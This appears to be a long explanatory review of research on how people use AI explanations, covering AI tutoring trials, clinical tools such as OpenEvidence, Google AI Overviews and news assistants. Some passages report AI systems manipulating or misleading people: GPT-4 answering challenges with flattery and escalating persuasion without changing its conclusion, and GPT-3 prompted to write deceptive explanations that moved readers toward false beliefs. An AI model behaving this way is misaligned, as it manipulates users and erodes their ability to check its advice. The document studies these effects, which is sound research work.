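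People may stop checking because the explanation gives them something else to look at. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they considered an AI's advice on shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, but these barely changed how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. They looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan, which they would have needed to check the advice.

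An explanation can also make people suspicious without making them more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and decided whether to override an AI's recommendation. They overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she", because they suspected gender bias. Those overrides were no more accurate than the ones made when the explanation highlighted task-relevant words.

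Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, reached a similar conclusion using AI models in place of human readers. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations of its predictions. The same two models acted as readers in five tasks, such as estimating how far off a prediction was. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the tasks. The models reported more confidence when they had extra text to read, regardless of its content, and they were worse at flagging predictions from unusual data. These results may be relevant to using AI models to check explanations, but they are weak evidence about people.

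All these explanations justified a recommendation rather than describing a research paper. That matters most for Marusich and colleagues' experiment, where participants already had the facts and the explanation could add little except an argument. A summary of a trial gives readers new facts, so the results do not mean that AI summaries of research are useless. The results apply more closely to a doctor who has asked what to prescribe and is deciding whether to open the paper.

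### Reasons for believing something false

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how people respond when an AI's explanation argues for something false. They had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, complete the sentences "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for news headlines, whether or not the headline was true. The 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received the AI's feedback and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a label of "true" or "false", and others saw the label with an explanation.

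A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 of a point in the team's statistical model, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than wrong labels did. Honest feedback raised belief in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, but people changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. Danry and colleagues think novelty may be the reason. Another possibility is that many people were roughly right to begin with, so they had less to change after honest feedback.

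People who scored well on a test of whether they stop to question their first answer were no better protected against deceptive explanations than others. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues did not test what participants really knew, so these people, like the self-described experts in Guo and colleagues' study, may not have been as knowledgeable as they felt.

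Real training may offer more protection. DHInsights describes a dermatology study in which an AI's plausible reasoning about unclear skin features convinced laypeople. Clinicians were much harder to persuade when the AI contradicted their own judgement. Using AI made the clinicians more accurate overall, but written explanations were not an especially good way to deliver its advice.

Participants were also better at resisting a false headline when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its conclusion would not follow even if every statement in it were true. Danry and colleagues imagine a chatbot arguing that vaccine production is the main cause of climate change because it involves lyophilization and chromatography. Both processes are real, but that doesn't make them a major source of greenhouse gases, and a reader can see that gap without knowing any chemistry. However, logical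 flaws made no significant difference when participants read an argument against a true headline, and a valid argument based on an invented fact has no such gap. Many of the errors in AI summaries, such as a missing age limit, are not errors of logic.

The team picked GPT-3's best explanations and deliberately had it argue for falsehoods, so the experiment does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a convincing false explanation. It does show that an explanation from a very early model could make an error more convincing. Marusich and colleagues cite later research by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to overestimate a language model's accuracy when they see its explanations.

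### Arguing with the model

A reader who doubts an explanation can ask the model to defend it. Goldman pointed out that when human experts leave objections unanswered, this gives novices a useful clue. Novices lose that clue if a model answers every objection, whether or not the model is right.

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Randazzo and colleagues logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the same conclusion. After further challenges, its replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and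 friendly language.

Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it had none, the consultants were not necessarily right to object, and a business student might defend a recommendation as stubbornly as GPT-4 did. It is also impossible to tell from a log of GPT-4's responses alone how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of them.

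Users sometimes need a model to persist. If a doctor wrongly insists that a trial included patients over 75, a good model should keep correcting the error. But if the model defends its wrong answers just as well as its right ones, the doctor learns nothing from the argument and may come away more confident. Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the chat and to ask for neutral answers instead of confident stories.

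### Thinking before reading the answer

Some researchers have had more success by changing when and how people see the AI's answer. Danry and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on food choices that limited people's access to the AI's recommendations to make them reason for themselves. Participants relied less on wrong advice but found the task more demanding, which may explain why few products work this way. In another experiment, people whose AI turned its explanation into a question became better at recognising logically flawed statements than people who received explanations from an AI that was always right.

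Less demanding changes may help too. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which highlighting inconsistencies in an AI's explanations reduced overreliance. In earlier work, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when a prediction came with an estimate of its uncertainty. They also cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgement about when to rely on a model. Other measures in that experiment reduced overreliance but slowed people down.

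The family doctor could use the first of these methods without new software. Before asking the model about the trial, the doctor would write down what the trial must have included for its result to apply to an 82-year-old with weak kidneys. That takes a minute, and an answer that left out age or kidney function would then look incomplete.

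## Trials of AI tutors

People who use AI explanations at work usually still have the AI available, so nobody finds out what they could do without it. Schools and universities test this with exams. In trials with thousands of people, researchers have let students learn with an AI tutor, taken it away, and compared their marks with those of students who never had it.

Most of these trials are about school mathematics, which is easier for an AI model to explain than research is. A teacher knows the answer to every exercise, and a developer can put that answer in the model's instructions before the lesson starts. No such answer key exists when a doctor asks about last week's drug trial.

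Education researchers usually report results in standard deviations (SD), dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of scores. A gain of 0.25 SD would lift a student from the middle of the class to about 60th out of 100, counting from the bottom. For comparison, *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites a review of 36 studies in which human tutors raised scores by 0.32 SD.

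The evidence is recent. In the first edition of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found only 20 papers that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. AI improved students' work while they were using it, but the results were mixed when they worked without it. Stanford SCALE's November 2026 update counts 52 such papers.

### Practice with ChatGPT in a Turkish school

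The best-known warning comes from *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, the researchers ran four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

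Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a chat window running on GPT-4, much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with longer instructions. These included the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the full solution.

Students who never had AI earned 28% of the marks in practice and 32% in the exam. GPT Base raised practice marks by 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 48%, but its users then scored 5 points lower in the exam, a relative loss of 17% (about 0.2 SD). GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 36 points, a relative gain of 127%, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who never had AI.

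GPT Base's users did not realize they had learned less, and GPT Tutor's users wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam.

GPT-4 often got math problems wrong in 2023. An earlier draft of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes a test that asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times. It was right 51% of the time and reasoned wrongly 42% of the time. The team found no evidence that students lost the most marks on exam problems resembling those GPT-4 had reasoned wrongly about, as would be expected if its bad explanations had misled them. Its arithmetic errors may have carried over to the exam a little, but that result could easily be due to chance.

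Bastani and colleagues think the students were copying. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" GPT Base's arithmetic errors also lowered students' practice marks about as much as its faulty reasoning did, although students at this level should have been able to spot wrong arithmetic if they were following the steps. A current model would get far more of the problems right, but students would get no more practice from copying its answers.

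### A tutor behind every message

Google tested its teaching model, LearnLM, in a trial with Eedi, a mathematics website for schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes the trial, which ran for seven weeks in 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When students got the first question of a unit wrong, the website showed some of them a pre-written hint and opened a chat for the others. A human tutor ran some of these chats alone. In the rest, LearnLM drafted the messages, and a tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. The 3,617 messages LearnLM drafted contained five factual errors. The students could not tell which kind of chat they were in.

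After a chat with either LearnLM or a human tutor, more than 90% of students corrected their answer on the second try, compared with 65% after a hint. Students then had to answer the first question of the next unit without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after a LearnLM chat, 60.7% after a chat with a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers calculate a 93.6% probability that the LearnLM chats really were better. This is encouraging, but weaker evidence than scientists normally accept for a new treatment.

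The tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most two characters changed, often to delete an emoji. They seldom edited a draft to correct a factual error. They made 44% of their edits to adjust the pace, typically because LearnLM kept asking questions after the student had understood and wanted to move on, and another 20% to change the tone. The trial therefore compared tutors who had a model's drafts with tutors who had none, and only LearnLM's messages had a second reader.

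The error rate of 0.14% may also be too low. The tutors who looked for errors after the trial checked only the 926 drafts that somebody had edited or rewritten, so they would have missed any error that a tutor had approved without noticing. No comparable figure exists for the human tutors' own messages. Even if the rate is right, a student who exchanged 50 messages in every maths lesson would meet about 12 errors a year if nobody reviewed the messages, according to an estimate in No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*. A student alone with a chatbot also has no classmates to notice a mistake and put up a hand, as they might when a teacher makes one in front of a class.

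Several accounts of the trial went further than its results. The headline of an Eedi press release said that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, although the interval includes zero. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* concluded that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", although a teacher had read every message. Eedi's longer account, *Launched*, was more careful and called the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

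*Launched* introduces a larger trial, again with Google DeepMind, of 1,525 students at ten UK schools over 12 weeks. The trial measures learning with a standardised test from another company. Its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026), lists four groups: fixed materials, a human tutor, and two versions of the AI tutor. One version gets only the current question, the student's answer and the likely misconception, while the other also gets the student's history. Human tutors review the messages from both versions, so the trial cannot measure what the review contributes. Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but none seem to be public as of early December.

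A Harvard-led trial will come closer to testing Eedi's AI tutor without a human reviewer. Goel (2026) reports in *Bridging the Gap* that the trial covers 28 UK schools and about 15,000 students, and runs until June 2027. The AI tutor starts a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins only when a student asks for help. But the comparison group has ordinary lessons, so the trial won't isolate the effect of human review.

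### Gemini in Sierra Leone

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, 2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which students used an AI tutor without anyone approving its messages. Google ran this trial too, with the organisation Fab AI. It involved 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes, chosen at random, spent half of their maths lessons using Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that mostly asks questions instead of giving solutions. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, put students in pairs at a tablet or computer, and afterwards led a discussion of what they had learned. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same training.

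The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be almost nothing or larger than that of most human tutoring. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside company paid by Google, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which classes had used Gemini, which makes bias in the marking unlikely.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) translates the eight-week gain into 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The conversion assumes that students in low- and middle-income countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 SD in a year, so the figure depends as much on how little these students usually learn as on how much Gemini helped them.

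Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The effect grew by 0.195 SD for each SD a student started above average. If that relationship holds across the range, students one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD and those one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges the problem, and the LearnLM Team suspects that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers held some students back.

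The students mainly sought direct answers in only about 5% of their conversations with Gemini, and only 2% of Gemini's messages gave a solution outright. This is strikingly different from the trial in Turkey, but the difference can't all be attributed to Gemini. The teachers had planned these lessons, and students worked in pairs on devices that the comparison classes didn't have, any of which may have helped.

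### Tutors that students ignored

Many students don't use an AI tutor when it is optional. Khan Academy, a free learning website, offers an AI tutor called Khanmigo, which schools can set to coach students without giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo for two years in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Khanmigo raised achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises do without AI.

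Nearly all students (96%) tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. Asher and colleagues, summarising the same trial, add that only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The small effect is therefore weak evidence of how well Khanmigo explains mathematics, since most students seldom asked it to.

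In a related experiment, *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school students help as soon as they made a mistake on a practice website called NUMI. They randomly varied which of two maths topics students practised, whether the help came from AI or from the website's ordinary support, and whether students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. With AI help, students worked more slowly but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. In a test one week later, the most promising gains came from combining AI help with the three-in-a-row rule. Those gains were mostly on the material students had practised and were only marginally significant, so they may not hold up.

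An AI assistant can also unintentionally leave students worse off. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports on an assistant that the University of Maryland built and planned to offer to all 40,000 of its students. The provost asked Jing Liu, a researcher there, to test it first. Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, and those 15 professors' students became less engaged and got lower grades.

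Liu's other study, of a maths tutor called Goblins in an Arizona school district, found a better result but is weaker evidence. Students who solved at least two problems a week with Goblins scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who used it less or not at all, but this may be because keener students used it more. Half of the 6,000 students used it that much, perhaps because their own teachers chose the problems and the tutor could speak seven languages besides English.

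Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (December 2026) describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool in the study struggled to give high-quality feedback.

### Explaining a mistake or helping someone fix it

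Asher and colleagues compared explanation with guided practice in an online experiment with 400 American adults. None of them could write an equation for a simple fencing problem, such as how 200 feet of fence can enclose a field beside a river. Each participant practised on three similar problems, with one of four kinds of feedback, and then took a test.

Some participants saw only the correct equation. A second group also got the same general explanation of why it was correct. A third group got that explanation plus a few sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash about their particular mistake. For a fourth group, the same model withheld the answer and asked a series of easier questions until the participant found it or had used up six replies. One participant in this group wrote an equation that left out a whole side of a dog yard to make room for a ten-foot gate. The tutor asked whether the gate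 took up the entire side, and the participant corrected the equation.

| Feedback | Minutes of practice | How helpful it felt (1 to 6) | Marks on new problems of the practised kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 6.8 | 4.2 | 41% |
| General explanation | 6.8 | 4.4 | 48% |
| General explanation and a personal one | 7.3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| Guided correction | 13.3 | 5.0 | 54% |

Participants found explanations more helpful than the bare answer, but neither the personal nor the general explanations reliably improved their marks. The personal explanations felt better than the general ones but taught people no more. Guo and colleagues compared AI summaries with human ones and found a similar gap between what readers liked and what they understood.

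Guided correction beat the two kinds of explanation by 0.24 SD. Asher and colleagues had publicly predicted that it would not, so they are unlikely to have been looking for this result. But the difference was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared on two other questions that went beyond the practised skills. Guided correction also took nearly twice as long. The other groups might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems, which the experiment did not test.

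Nobody reviewed the tutor's messages, but the model already had the correct equation and an explanation of it, so it never had to solve a problem itself.

### What separates the gains from the losses

| Trial | Who ran it | Comparison group | Difference in later work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, GPT Base | University researchers | Textbook and notes | −0.2 SD |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | University researchers | Textbook and notes | No clear difference |
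| UK, LearnLM | The developers, Google and Eedi | Human tutors | +5.5 percentage points (−1.4 to +12.4) |
| Sierra Leone, Gemini | The developer, Google, with Fab AI | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Tennessee, Khanmigo | University researchers | Students not assigned to it | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
| Online, guided correction | University researchers | Written explanations | +0.24 SD, practised skills only |

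The comparison groups differ too much for a ranking of the tutors. Beating an ordinary lesson in a school that lacks qualified teachers is much easier than beating a trained tutor working with one student. The most favourable school trials are also Google's own. Bastani and colleagues and Asher and colleagues also built the tutors they tested, but as research tools, and Maryland published unfavourable results about its own assistant. Google's results deserve to be taken seriously, especially those from Sierra Leone, where the trial used outside tests, but an independent repeat would be more informative than another trial by Google.

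Students tended to gain when they had to do the work themselves. In the UK trial and in guided correction, students got help only after they had tried and failed. GPT Base's users could ask for the answer before thinking about the problem. Telling a model to withhold answers isn't enough, because users can ignore the model, as Khanmigo's did.

Reyes describes an experiment in which some university students could use AI while they studied and wrote an essay. A week later, they wrote another without it. Their second essays were better in style and relevance than those of students who had not had AI, and the improvement was larger among those who had used AI to explain concepts. Students who had let it write for them lost their earlier gains in quality. The students chose how to use the AI, so the more serious ones may have preferred explanations. But the result suggests that an explanation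 can help people learn if they still have to write the essay themselves.

The effect of errors is harder to judge because most of these trials included safeguards against them. GPT Tutor was given the teachers' solutions, LearnLM was given a description of the student's misconception and had a teacher reading its drafts, and the guided-correction tutor was given the right equation. When Li and colleagues planted errors in a statistics chatbot and left learners to find them, practice scores fell by about half. The Turkish experiment can't show how much errors affect later learning, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had correct ones to work from. To separate the effects of withholding answers and having correct ones, researchers would need to test a tutor that gives correct answers freely and another that gives hints without having the solution.

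Explanations of new research seldom come with either safeguard. A maths teacher can quickly check a message about parallel lines, but someone checking a message about a drug trial has to read the paper, so reviewing every message would take much longer. The LearnLM researchers think their UK trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where questions don't have one precise answer.

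The harm that Bastani and colleagues found does not carry over directly to applied users either, because a doctor who copies a correct dose still treats the patient properly, whereas a student who copies a correct answer misses the purpose of the exercise. Over years, though, copying could leave the doctor less able to notice a wrong dose.

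## AI explanations in everyday use: medicine, search and news

Everyday use has fewer safeguards than most of the tutoring trials had. Doctors, patients and people looking up the news get answers directly from the system, and whether anyone corrects a mistake depends on who sees it.

### What doctors ask OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a website and app where clinicians can ask questions in ordinary language, with patient details if relevant, and get a summary of the medical research with links to the references. The company began with material that US government agencies publish freely, according to *OpenEvidence*, a librarians' review by Martyniuk and McNeil (2026). The company has since signed licensing deals with Cochrane and with publishers such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its chief executive has confirmed that it trained its model on the full text of that journal, but Martyniuk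 and McNeil could not establish whether it did the same with the other licensed sources. A doctor may therefore not know how much of a paper the system has had access to.

Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes research on 950,000 American clinicians who used the AI service OpenEvidence. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians asked 270 million questions in that time. A French-language account of the same research, iamedicale's *OpenEvidence* (2026), adds that a third of the questions were about treatment and that between 35% and 88%, depending on the specialty, fell outside the doctor's own field. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the study did not measure whether the answers were right.

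No one reads OpenEvidence's answers before the doctor does. UpToDate, an older reference work, names each article's authors, discloses their interests and costs $579 a year. OpenEvidence lists no authors and is free to verified clinicians because it carries advertising, some of it from drug companies, as Gizmodo reports. This gives the company the kind of interest Goldman advises novices to look for, though it doesn't prove that advertising affects the answers.

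The answers also change, which makes them harder to check than an UpToDate article. In April 2026, Martyniuk and McNeil asked OpenEvidence's in-depth version about cervical screening for women aged 18 to 30, and it cited 13 references. When they asked again four weeks later, it cited 23.

American regulators mostly leave the checking to the doctor. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA now doesn't enforce its medical device rules on such software when it recommends a single treatment, as long as a clinician can review the reasoning, according to the newsletter The Compliance Signal (2026). A cardiologist can review an answer about heart failure well, but many of the questions come from doctors asking about fields other than their own, where they have less knowledge to check the answer against. OpenEvidence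 withdrew its app from the UK and the EU in April 2026, citing regulatory uncertainty, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

### Company claims and rival tests

OpenEvidence announced in September 2026 that its Darwin model had scored 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). It has also launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the studies an answer cites (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). But an answer can still misreport an excellent study. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early evaluations, found no invented citations but did find errors of interpretation in answers whose citations were accurate.

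Two larger evaluations from 2026 contradict each other, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts the dispute. Researchers at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, found that three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed OpenEvidence. AI models judged the answers to 500 benchmark questions, and 12 physicians judged the answers to 100 real questions from doctors. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest because the researchers had once asked for access to its system to build their own product. The researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their relevant interests.

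Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without knowing which system had produced each answer. The physicians judged OpenEvidence's answer more accurate than GPT-5.5's 45% of the time, less accurate 15% of the time, and equally accurate the rest of the time. OpenEvidence also did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but by smaller margins.

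The company helped run this study, emailing the survey to 12,000 physicians and paying those who took part. Only 1.2% finished it. Half of the comparisons took about two minutes or less, which left little time to look anything up. OpenEvidence's biggest lead in the main analysis was for the quality of its sources, although the physicians in that analysis saw the answers without their citations and could judge only the sources named in the text. The lead remained among physicians who saw the citations.

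Each evaluation may have favoured the kind of tool its questions came from. Feng and colleagues point out that the NYU questions came from a version of ChatGPT for organisations and their own came from OpenEvidence, and that doctors may take different questions to each. One doctor told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for tricky cases. OpenEvidence also did better on 187 questions from an outside benchmark, but by a smaller margin. Neither evaluation measured how many answers were wrong enough to matter.

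Benjamin, Masters and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of OpenEvidence on a small scale in *Promise or Precaution*. In mid-2025, eleven clinicians in six countries, all of whom co-wrote the study, gave it ten common cases and specified where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. But most of the references were American, and the possible diagnoses for a child with a fever in Kenya omitted malaria. A visiting American doctor might not notice that omission, which would be obvious to a doctor in Nairobi.

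### Advice that could do serious harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) counted dangerous mistakes in answers to 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians rated thousands of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. An answer contained a potentially severe error if it recommended a harmful action or left out a necessary one, and all three physicians who rated that action had judged the possible harm severe.

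Across 20 general models and four clinical tools that search the literature, the share of cases with such an error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The clinical tools, which included OpenEvidence, had the lowest rates. AMBOSS, which makes one of the four, claims in *Independent benchmark* (2026) that its tool beat the other three, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among them in severe errors.

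More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are also the main fault in AI summaries of papers. These rates probably overstate the danger to patients. The program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and a competent doctor does many routine things without a reminder. Wu and colleagues also calculated that a doctor who did nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system they tested was safer than no advice, and patients can wait a long time for a specialist's advice.

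In the same work, 101 American generalist physicians each wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Their plans were better when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than those many AI systems produced alone. The physicians left out many good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them, though they also thought of useful actions that it had missed. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's.

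### When patients ask

Members of the public miss out on much more of what a model can tell them. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults to act out medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. The participants had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

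| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right action when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used these models listed a relevant condition less than 35% of the time. Those without a model had 1.76 times the odds of listing one. About 43% of participants chose the right action, and having a model made no significant difference.

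Part of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more information later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and got narrow answers.

The rest of the loss came after the model had replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about half as many participants put one in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models' replies were sometimes at fault too. When two people described almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the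 brain, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

The participants were acting, and someone with a real headache might describe it better and consider the answer more carefully. The models date from 2024, and a newer one may be better at asking for missing details, but developers cannot easily find out without testing it with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the results were better than those with people and only weakly related to them. Scores on medical exam questions did not predict the results with people any better, which is one reason not to read much into a perfect score on MedQA.

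The physicians in Wu and colleagues' study used a much newer model and also left out good advice, but they benefited from using the model overall. Doctors probably know better than patients what to tell a model and which of its suggestions to take seriously.

Newer products for patients can also give wrong advice, even when patients understand it correctly. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. In their own test, OpenEvidence's errors tended towards caution. Such errors can send people to hospital needlessly, but a missed emergency is usually worse.

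### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results, so many people read AI explanations they didn't ask for. In early January 2026, The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that some of them contained dangerous medical errors. In one, the advice for people with pancreatic cancer was to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists advise the opposite, and according to Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), they warned that following the summary's advice could make patients more likely to die. Other summaries gave misleading information about liver function tests.

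Google has no editor who approves each summary, so the checking happened afterwards and by chance. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, health groups, charities and professionals had raised concerns before the newspaper investigated. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* reports Google's reply that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" and that the summaries are broadly accurate and link to reputable sources.

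Google nevertheless removed some of the summaries, as Gregory (2026) reported in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*. Patient Safety Learning (2026) dates that report to 11 January, nine days after the first. This is quick, but the nine days start when the newspaper first reported the errors, and nobody outside Google knows how long the errors had already been online. People who had already changed their diet would have learned of the mistake only if they saw the news.

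In a later article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, Gregory reported that Google's warnings that the advice may be wrong were not prominent enough.

An investigation like this proves that serious errors reach users, but not how often. Suppose a system gives *N* answers, a share *e* of them contain a serious error, and people report a share *r* of those errors. The number of reports is then

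reports = *N* × *e* × *r*.

If charities report 20 errors after a million health summaries, there may have been only 20 errors, or 20,000 of which people reported one in a thousand. An outsider knows the number of reports but not the error rate or the share of errors reported, and often not the number of summaries either. The share reported can be small, as it was among the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study.

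The errors people report are not typical, because obvious errors are more likely to be noticed. Staff at pancreatic cancer charities know the correct diet well, so they can easily spot advice that is the exact opposite of theirs. A summary that omits a side effect of an uncommon drug is much less likely to attract attention. Google may be right that its summaries are mostly accurate, and a handful of examples can't refute that. To find out, someone would have to grade a random sample of the summaries people saw, and Google is best placed to draw that sample.

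Such a sample would need a comparison with the web pages people would have read instead, which the Guardian's examples don't include. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants without a model mostly relied on ordinary search or what they already knew, and more than half of them still chose the wrong course of action.

### Journalists who graded the news

Researchers can estimate an error rate without a company's records if they choose the questions themselves and grade every answer. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, did this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked common questions about the news, such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term. According to the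 German broadcaster DW (2025), they judged the answers against their own expertise and professional sources, without knowing which assistant had written each one.

The EBU and BBC report found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers. The figure rises to 81% when minor problems are included, according to ASIS International. The most common significant problem, in 31% of answers, was with sourcing, for example when an assistant attributed a wrong claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. Such an error can damage the broadcaster's reputation and mislead a reader who trusts it. But an answer can have poor sources and still get the facts right, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false.

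Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 17%, and Gemini produced more than half of all the answers with sourcing problems. The overall figure is therefore well below Gemini's rate and higher than that of any other assistant.

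On questions about BBC news, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 BBC study to 37% in the later study. All four companies update their products often, so neither figure is a good guide to their current answers. The EBU (2025) called for continuing independent monitoring and was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

The graders worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers and object to how the assistants use their reporting. They knew they were grading an AI assistant, but not which one. They did not grade human journalism in the same way, so the study cannot show whether reading an article would have informed people better. Sumner and colleagues found that health news often exaggerates, but they looked for different faults.

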